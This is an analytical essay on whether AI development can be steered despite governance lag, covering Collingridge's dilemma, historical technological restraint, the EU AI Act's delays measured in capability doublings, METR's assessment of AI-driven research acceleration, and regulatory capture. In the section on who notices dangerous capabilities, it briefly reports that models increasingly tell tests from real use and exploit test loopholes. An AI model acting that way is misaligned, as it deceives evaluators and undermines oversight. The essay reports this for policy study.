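# Can AI development be steered if governance cannot keep pace?

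## What it would mean to steer AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, international bodies and the companies themselves have tried to set terms for these models through laws, safety tests, voluntary pledges and limits on chip sales. New models arrive every few months, while a major statute can take years to negotiate. The question of whether such slow decisions can still change a technology's course is older than AI, and scholars of technology developed much of the vocabulary for it decades ago.

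Steering AI development means using collective decisions to deliberately change its pace, direction, safeguards or availability from what they would otherwise have been. An unintended chip shortage may slow AI down, but it is not steering. Neither is a law that orders companies to go on doing what they already do, because it changes nothing. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without a rule, so any claim that the rule worked rests partly on inference.

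The first researchers to splice DNA between organisms steered the pace of their field in the 1970s by organising a moratorium on their own work and then agreeing guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists this case among many others. DARPA, the US military's research agency, changed the direction of its computing research in the early 1990s when it ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing such as simulating nuclear explosions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This counts as steering only to the extent that shared rules or outside pressure moved the companies to do it. US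 export controls steer availability by limiting China's access to high-performance chips.

### The dilemma of control

The best-known account of why steering is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harm exists or is coming while they can still change the technology, but they rarely know in time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

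*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 anyone could easily have changed the car's design or use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time Collingridge wrote, the harms were obvious, but the car was very hard to change because so much else had come to depend on it. This dependence explains the later half of the dilemma, since a society that wants to change a mature technology must also change all the others that have grown up around it.

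Because early prediction fails, Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than give up on control, so that they can find mistakes quickly and undo them at little expense. That favours keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few very large ones that need specialised and costly infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument. AI development, in which a handful of companies train models in enormous data centres, is close to the opposite of what Collingridge recommended in that neglected part.

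Croy points out a problem with this remedy, though. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy responds that foresight is a matter of degree, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. The same seems true of AI, where some dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, are already visible and others remain conjecture.

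Bengio and colleagues call policymakers' version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, but acting too early can waste effort and also entrench measures that do not work.

### The pacing problem

Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would face Collingridge's dilemma, because its members still would not know which law to pass. The pacing problem is the further difficulty that legislatures, agencies and courts move more slowly than the technologies they oversee. The legal scholar Gary Marchant did much to establish the idea. Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, turned it into a "law of disruption", which Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) quotes: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change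 incrementally." This describes a real pattern but is not literally true in every case, since governments sometimes act within days and some technologies stall for decades. As a result of the lag, some products fall under rules meant for an earlier generation, and others fall under no rules at all.

The governance lag is the time between a change in AI that calls for a response and the moment a response takes effect. A long lag can result from slowness, incapacity or regulatory capture. In the case of slowness, a body has the will and the means to act but takes too long to draft, consult and vote. In the case of incapacity, it lacks the staff, knowledge, legal power or votes it needs, whatever its intentions. In regulatory capture, a regulated industry's influence shifts rules or agencies towards its interest and away from the public's. The three can look the same from outside, because in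 each case the public waits for a rule that does not come, but a quicker procedure shortens the lag only when the cause is slowness.

### Whether anyone can steer a technology

All of this assumes that a prompt, competent and honest government could steer a technology if it tried, which some scholars doubt. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology follows its own logic and carries society along. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. He explained his argument in a February 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

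Dafoe's version relies on competition rather than on any will in the technology itself. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and gains an economic or military advantage, the rest must eventually adopt it too or lose ground. An older school of historians had said that technology merely opens a door; Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This pressure is mostly invisible because governments and firms anticipate defeat and adjust before it happens. That would explain why scholars who study a single invention closely find many choices and accidents, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody chose.

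One of Dafoe's examples is British electricity. Britain started with small local power systems, which suited its preference for local control, and kept them until around the Second World War, when the extra cost became too great and it switched to a national grid. Dafoe concludes that reformers should look for places where their efforts will have lasting effects and avoid those where structural pressures would work against them. He is also cautious about choosing a safer technical path in advance, because someone would have to identify two workable paths and foresee where each one leads.

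Grace starts from the opposite observation, that the world "barely pursues any technologies", even some very valuable ones. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, despite having no explicit agreement to avoid them, and even though Grace expects that the technology would make them more competitive. This last case counts against Dafoe's view, because competition should have pushed someone to adopt the technology. But it doesn't refute that view, because any advantage would take a generation to appear, and such a distant threat creates little pressure to compete.

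Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, assembled a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas argues that people underrate how common such restraint is because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the ones nobody built.

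Some cases on these lists are not steering, because no one made a collective decision to hold the technology back. The flying shuttle reached weavers in 1733, some five thousand years after weaving began, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Such cases are still evidence against the idea that useful technologies arrive on schedule. Maas also concedes that officials dropped some projects because they thought them unworkable or too expensive. Without all these cases, the list is shorter but still long enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, so the more useful question is when restraint lasts.

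### A restraint that failed and one that held

Dafoe's central case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The country had firearms when their rule began, but the regime gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan largely did without guns for roughly two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated what their cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe says that Japan lost the technology altogether, but his argument requires only that Japanese arms did not improve while Western arms did.

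(A determinist might object to drawing lessons from feudal societies at all. criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, Maas's later essay on the subject, finds no principled line that would exclude them, and Dafoe's own best case is one.)

Geoengineering is a contrasting case. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year in direct costs and bring global benefits of perhaps $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. At the time of the study, no large country was doing it. Most climate scientists opposed even the research, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments. Without experiments, nobody could show that the risks were small, so governments held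 off. AI Impacts dates this restraint from 1974 or 2006, depending on what counts as the start.

Three conditions seem to separate the cases. The most important is what an outsider gains by going ahead. Western guns gave their owners the power to compel Japan, whereas a country that cools the planet gains no comparable power over countries that refrained, and they share in the cooling. The second condition is whether there is a stage that opponents can block. Geoengineering has to pass through outdoor experiments, and the people best placed to run them mostly objected. The shogun controlled only Japan's gunsmiths, so he could not block gunmaking abroad. The third condition is timing. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of one that exists.

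The third condition is who holds the lead. During the covid pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but the vaccines were less effective, which the same AI Impacts essay attributes to the best medical research still being in the West. A country in the lead can stay cautious for longer than one that has fallen behind. Japan did not have a lead, but the sea protected it until steamships came.

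Frontier AI is more like the guns than the particles in what rivals stand to gain, because better models make money and affect military power. Maas lists features that helped past restraint: a distant, uncertain payoff with no profits along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged these absent or weaker in AI. But the companies that matter are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, and they depend on specialised chips, so a regulator would have fewer places to watch than the shogun would have had. Restraint can also be worthwhile without being permanent. Japan's lasted two hundred years, and Grace objects to treating any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all.

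### Who governs frontier AI in December 2026

No single body is in charge of AI development. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay written before the EU had finished its AI law, argued that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. That still describes much of the current situation.

The companies make most of the important decisions, such as what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Twelve of them published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These are rules a company sets for itself about which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

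The US federal government has the greatest potential reach because many of the leading companies are American. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judged earlier in 2026 that Washington preferred to shield the industry from regulation. In September 2026, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to a November account by the law firm Arnold & Porter. States can pass their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them (preemption), and Trump has tried to stop states from passing such laws.

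The European Union has the most ambitious statute, the AI Act, which it finalised in 2024 and is bringing into force in stages. Most major AI companies have agreed to a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The EU has few frontier companies of its own, and France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the Act's requirements for the underlying models. Chatham House puts the money allocated to enforcement at €1 billion, compared with an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 alone. Regulators do not need to match that sum, but they need enough engineers and computing power to test a model without relying on the developer's claims, and Chatham House finds that they mostly lack both.

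China directs some of its AI laboratories through the state and has shown that it will discipline its technology companies at great cost. Its campaign from 2020 to 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their share value, according to Just Security, and split the e-commerce group Alibaba into six. But Chatham House thinks China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods, and any enforceable treaty would probably require such inspections.

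The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give governments a shared source of evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give them a place to talk. The UN generally cannot override a member state on technology, and because it works by consensus, its agreements tend to go only as far as the most reluctant members will accept.

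## Measuring how far rules fall behind the technology

Governance lag, or response time, is the sum of four stages, which show where the delay occurs. The noticing stage runs from a change in AI until a body with the power to respond learns of it. The deciding stage lasts until that body adopts a rule. The implementation stage lasts until the rule becomes binding, while companies prepare and officials write guidance. The enforcement stage lasts until an authority can investigate and punish a breach.

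Whether that sum is too long depends on how much time there is to act. That time runs from the first test result that shows a dangerous capability until the capability is widely available, including in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A rule that takes effect later may still improve the next models, but it cannot take the capability away from people who already have it.

The developer controls the early part of the window by choosing how long to hold a model back. The rest depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, a gap of months as of December 2026. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American or European law may not reach their makers.

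Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a company's tests show its new model can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. The company releases the model with safeguards a month later, and an open-weight model matches it eight months after that, so regulators have nine months from the test result to respond. A legislature that needs three months to learn of the result, twelve to pass a law and six to bring it into effect will be a year late, even if enforcement is immediate. If it passes the law twice as fast, it will still be six months late. But if it has already passed a law that imposes duties on any developer whose tests give such a result, the response takes nine months, which is just in time. Deciding in advance therefore saves more time than deciding quickly. Standing powers can have the same effect, as when one emergency order withdrew two models within hours.

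### Who notices first

Developers run the first tests on their own models, so they usually know about a new capability well before any government does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of the delay. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was checking Anthropic's account of the danger that AI would speed up AI research. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, 113 days later.

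Outsiders who follow only public models may notice later still. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public data fit a single jump in progress, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The data no longer fit that pattern once Anthropic's recent unreleased models are included, which raises the estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

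Sometimes the developer does not know about a dangerous capability either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so such a capability could go undetected before release. It could then spread before anyone has the test result that should have marked the start of the window.

### The EU AI Act, counted in doublings

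How much a five-year delay matters depends on how quickly the field changes, so a comparison needs a unit of progress. A common choice is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines and tracks. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that estimates the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

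The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. It is also an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days on average over the whole record, which starts with models from 2019. This is growth of about 3.6 times a year. Bengio and colleagues separately found a roughly similar rate for programming, where the tasks that agents complete reliably had grown from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year.

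The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force that August. Duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Dividing the length of each stage by the doubling time gives the following result.

| Stage | Ends | Days | Doublings at a steady pace | Doublings if the doubling time halves midway |
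|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 13 June 2024 | 1,149 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Putting into effect | 2 August 2025 | 415 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Enforcing | 2 August 2026 | 365 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Total | | 1,929 | 9.8 | 14.7 |

If the doubling time stayed constant, the length of task that AI could complete grew about 900-fold between the proposal and the start of enforcement. If the doubling time halved at the midpoint, to about 98 days, the length grew about 27,000-fold. The second half of the period would then contain twice as many doublings, which raises the total number by half, and each extra doubling multiplies the task length by two.

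The midpoint falls in December 2023, within days of the political agreement on the Act's main terms. So in the faster case, two thirds of the doublings came after negotiators had agreed on those terms. The faster case is plausible. In its first paper on the measure, METR raised the possibility that doublings had sped up in 2024 to one every three to five months, although it had only six data points.

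The calculation depends heavily on its starting date, more than on the statistical uncertainty in the doubling time. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Counting instead from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives 1,341 days and 6.8 doublings. METR gave a range of 162 to 223 days for an almost identical estimate of the doubling time on its older set of tasks, which gives 8.7 to 11.9 doublings over the full period. Anyone who quotes a governance lag should therefore name the event they counted from.

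### The postponements

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, delayed another part of the Act. Euronews (2025) reported on 19 November 2025 that the Commission wanted more time for the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications, which were due on 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by safety law. At the steady pace, there would be 12.3 doublings between the 2021 proposal and the first date, and 13.5 by the second.

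Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that this was partly because lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The EU had adopted the duty and set its date, but the detail companies needed to comply was not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline they removed.

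The postponement did not cover general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the bans took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission presented the package. A ban on a specific practice can take effect sooner than a general duty, partly because it needs fewer technical standards to explain it.

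The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to legal force, a useful estimate of how fast the EU can amend a law when a deadline is close. That is still longer than one doubling at METR's long-run rate.

### How good the unit is

Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are easier than others, so a count of ten doublings could include several easy ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

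The unit is also unreliable at long horizons. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Some of its human completion times are estimates because nobody has reliably timed a person on those tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

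Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark exaggerates what AI does at work. Naam compares projections from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy tasks. A constant gap would not affect the number of doublings, which depends only on growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. If that continues, the table above overstates how far the technology moved in practice.

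Other evidence points towards a faster pace. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

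The most detailed outside evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

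The central estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

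METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this guess very uncertain. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs of this ability. Technology writer Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

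Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

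The table's last column assumes that the rate of progress doubles, which halves the time between equal steps. The assessment makes that assumption more plausible for the present, at least at one company. But dividing METR's 196.5 days by 1.9 would not give a reliable estimate, because the two figures come from different tests and different baseline years.

It can also take some argument to settle whether a threshold has been crossed, even when the wording was agreed in advance and the data are in hand. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which applies when progress is, or should soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but had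 no part in the assessment.) Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently. On 10 November it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

### Rules that are out of date on arrival

A law can fall behind because the technology has moved away from what the law measures, and counting days does not capture this kind of lag. Thresholds for training computation are the clearest example. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

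Caputo (2025), a researcher at Oxford, explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* why a threshold based on the size of training runs appealed to lawmakers. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so a regulator can see who is preparing one. More training also improved models fairly predictably. And the threshold spared small firms, since only rich companies could reach it.

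A threshold based on training computation works less well when a model can improve after training by doing more computation each time someone uses it. Imagine two models, each trained with half the threshold amount. The first answers immediately, while the second works through thousands of intermediate steps and solves much harder problems in mathematics or programming. Both fall below the threshold because it includes only the computation used in training. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model of the second kind, in September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act entered into force and almost eleven months before the threshold's duties began to apply.

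Bengio and colleagues found that more computation in initial training was still improving models, a year after Caputo suggested that progress from larger training runs might be ending. Caputo's prediction therefore looks too strong, and a threshold on training computation still covers the developers who train on the largest scale. However, it can miss a smaller model that uses a lot of computation when it runs, and regulators cannot use it to tell which model above the threshold is the most dangerous.

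The Act does allow for this, since the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities and must keep the criteria up to date. But Caputo expects the AI Office to rely mainly on the number in practice, because it cannot closely examine every model and the number is a simple place to start. He finds a similar weakness in the Act's vocabulary. The Act regulates "models", but much of the risk may now come from agents and other systems that developers build around a model.

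Other parts of the same law become outdated far more slowly. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks is not tied to any technique, so it applies to a reasoning model as well as it did to the chatbots of 2022. Negligence law's requirement of reasonable care works the same way, because what counts as reasonable changes with what careful developers know and do. Ten doublings may leave such a duty almost intact while making a technical threshold useless. But companies learn exactly what a broad duty requires only from later guidance or court rulings, and that wait is also a lag. The AI Act combines both kinds of rule, because its broad duty depends on a technical threshold that becomes outdated quickly.

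A count of doublings can also exaggerate the problem when the harm has little to do with frontier capability. An employer's CV-screening system does not become more biased because AI agents can now write longer programs. Postponing the high-risk rules delays protection for job applicants, but the number affected depends on how many employers use such systems, which METR's measure does not track.

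### The case for waiting

The training threshold is also a good argument for delay. Lawmakers picked the best indicator they had, and a new technique weakened it before the rule applied. The high-risk rules give some support for delay too, since the EU set a date before the necessary standards existed and then had to withdraw it. A legislature that waits may learn which dangers are real and write a rule to fit them, without making companies prepare for requirements that will change.

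Naam's figures strengthen this case. If the popular projections are too high by a factor of 30 or more, lawmakers who relied on them would be preparing for systems that do not exist. But forecasts have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A government that had waited because of those expectations would have had to revise its plans in November.

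Waiting for a better rule can be a mistake because some harms cannot be undone. Let *m* be the expected harm from acting early with a badly designed rule, *q* the chance that serious harm occurs during the wait, and *H* the size of the part that nobody can repair. Even if waiting removes every mistake from the rule, it is worthwhile only when *m* is greater than *q* × *H*. Faster progress tends to raise *q* for any fixed delay, since a year contains 1.9 doublings at METR's long-run pace and 3.7 at twice that pace.

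*H* varies even more. An employer can switch off a biased screening system, and a court can compensate at least some of the people the system rejected. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies, and a user with the right skills can strip out its safeguards. This reasoning supports the EU's decision to delay the rules on high-risk uses while keeping the date for general-purpose models. It doesn't justify every early rule for frontier AI, because a bad rule may also be hard to remove. It favours the easily corrected decisions that Collingridge recommended, such as duties to test models and report the results.

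Such duties also give legislators the information they are supposed to gain by waiting. A legislature learns little from delay if companies keep the evidence to themselves, and most of what METR found most informative about Anthropic's acceleration is still secret. Mowshowitz, following a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress subpoena the company and read the full version.

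## Telling capture apart from slowness and incapacity

Capture and incapacity need different remedies. Hiring more engineers will only make a captured agency better at writing rules that suit the industry. Officials who do not understand the technology will understand it even less if they are kept away from the companies, which hold most of the facts.

Capture is easy to confuse with incapacity. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed policy experts about industry influence. One expert, citing the racially targeted housing adverts that Facebook had enabled, said that technology companies had sometimes broken old rules for ten years because enforcers "didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to apply those rules online. On this account, the regulators needed skills more than independence, though an outsider might have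 thought they were protecting a rich company.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler wrote the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry could obtain from politicians in exchange for votes and money, whereas economists had usually explained it as a government's response to market failures such as monopoly. A government can hand out subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, which no company can do alone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on regulating AI, quotes Stigler's conclusion that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

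The theory relies on some groups having more reason to act than others. Suppose a licensing rule is worth $100 million a year to each of three companies and costs 100 million customers $4 a year each. Each company can pay for a lot of lobbying with its gain, but no customer will spend even a day fighting over $4. The rule can therefore pass even though customers lose $400 million a year and the companies gain only $300 million.

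However, an industry's gain from a rule does not prove capture. Safety rules that give passengers the confidence to fly benefit both airlines and passengers. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, set out a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book they edited. The test requires anyone who alleges capture to identify a public interest, show that the policy departs from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry acted to cause that departure. This excludes bad policies that industry had no part in and successful lobbying for policies that help the public.

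Carpenter also distinguished the capture Stigler described, in which companies use rules to shut out competitors, from "corrosive" capture, in which they weaken or prevent rules. Corrosive capture is harder to detect because the result is often that no rule exists.

With AI, it is hard even to agree on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. Two analysts could agree on every fact about a lobbying campaign and still disagree about whether it led to capture, if only one of them counts faster innovation as a public benefit. It helps to first state a narrow goal, such as stopping the release of models that help novices make biological weapons, and then ask whether the policy moved away from it.

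### Money, information, careers and outlook

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They spoke to people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

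Only four interviews identified donations and gifts, the most familiar channel of capture, as important at the time, but 13 identified advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners. Wei and colleagues cite one count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

Companies also influence officials through information. Agenda-setting, or steering what officials discuss and which problems they notice, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other mechanism. Companies withholding facts or sharing them selectively came up in nine. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can produce at will. This kind of influence depends on incapacity, since an agency that can test a model itself is much harder to mislead.

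An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it, and a former official can sell contacts and inside knowledge. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The experts disagreed about how much these career incentives mattered in the United States. Some expected them to matter more once Congress passed AI rules, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules.

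A shared outlook can influence officials without any payment or promise. The status of technology executives came up in seven interviews, and some politicians admire these executives and want to be near them. Executives who oppose regulation also tend to present engineers as the only people who really understand AI, and outside critics as out of date. This kind of influence is the hardest to prove, because an official may agree with a company for good reasons.

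Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are informed opinions from early 2024, before the AI election committees existed. The list interviewees saw may have prompted some of their answers. The counts show which mechanisms experts considered relevant, but not how often those mechanisms changed a policy.

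### What news coverage can prove

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count capture mechanisms in news coverage. They defined 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 articles. They took 25 articles from a collection that experts had built while following the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two team members coded each article separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. The team found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

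The coding was hard to do consistently. Before their discussions, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common.

The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The experts' collection deliberately focused on influence over regulation, so its higher figures are unsurprising. Neither lobbying figure estimates how common lobbying is.

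Some of the 27 mechanisms would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, breaks a rule without necessarily changing it. The list also includes governments adopting the industry's framing, but officials might have reached the same view independently.

News reports can establish that a meeting, a donation or a job change happened, and the order of events. That is often enough to justify an investigation. They cannot establish how common such events are, because journalists favour unusual stories and never hear about many private meetings. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three around the Paris summit of 2025, which could mean that influence grew or only that reporters became more interested in it. News reports also rarely show what an official would have done without the contact. Birhane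 and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

### The order withdrawn in May 2026

In May 2026 the White House withdrew a draft executive order on AI, reportedly after calls from industry figures. Slowness and incapacity are weak explanations, because officials had already written the text and a president can sign an order without a vote in Congress.

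To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the draft served an identifiable public interest and that the calls caused its withdrawal. The calls came before the withdrawal, but Trump may not have needed much persuading, since he had already revoked Biden's AI order. However, a general dislike of regulation does not explain why his own staff prepared a draft, or why he dropped it when he did. The calls might explain both the reversal and its timing, but so might a late objection from an agency or a legal defect in the text.

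The most useful evidence would come from comparing the draft with the order that Trump signed on 2 June. The case for capture would be strong if the changes matched the callers' requests and weakened a protection that other advisers wanted to keep, but weak if they mostly fixed legal problems. Records of the calls would also help, because they could show whether executives pointed out factual mistakes or threatened to withhold political support. The reported facts alone make corrosive capture plausible but don't prove it.

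### The blocked Senate bills

The US Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent unless a senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act this way in September 2026 (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, citing risks and the need to better understand AI regulation, according to Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026).

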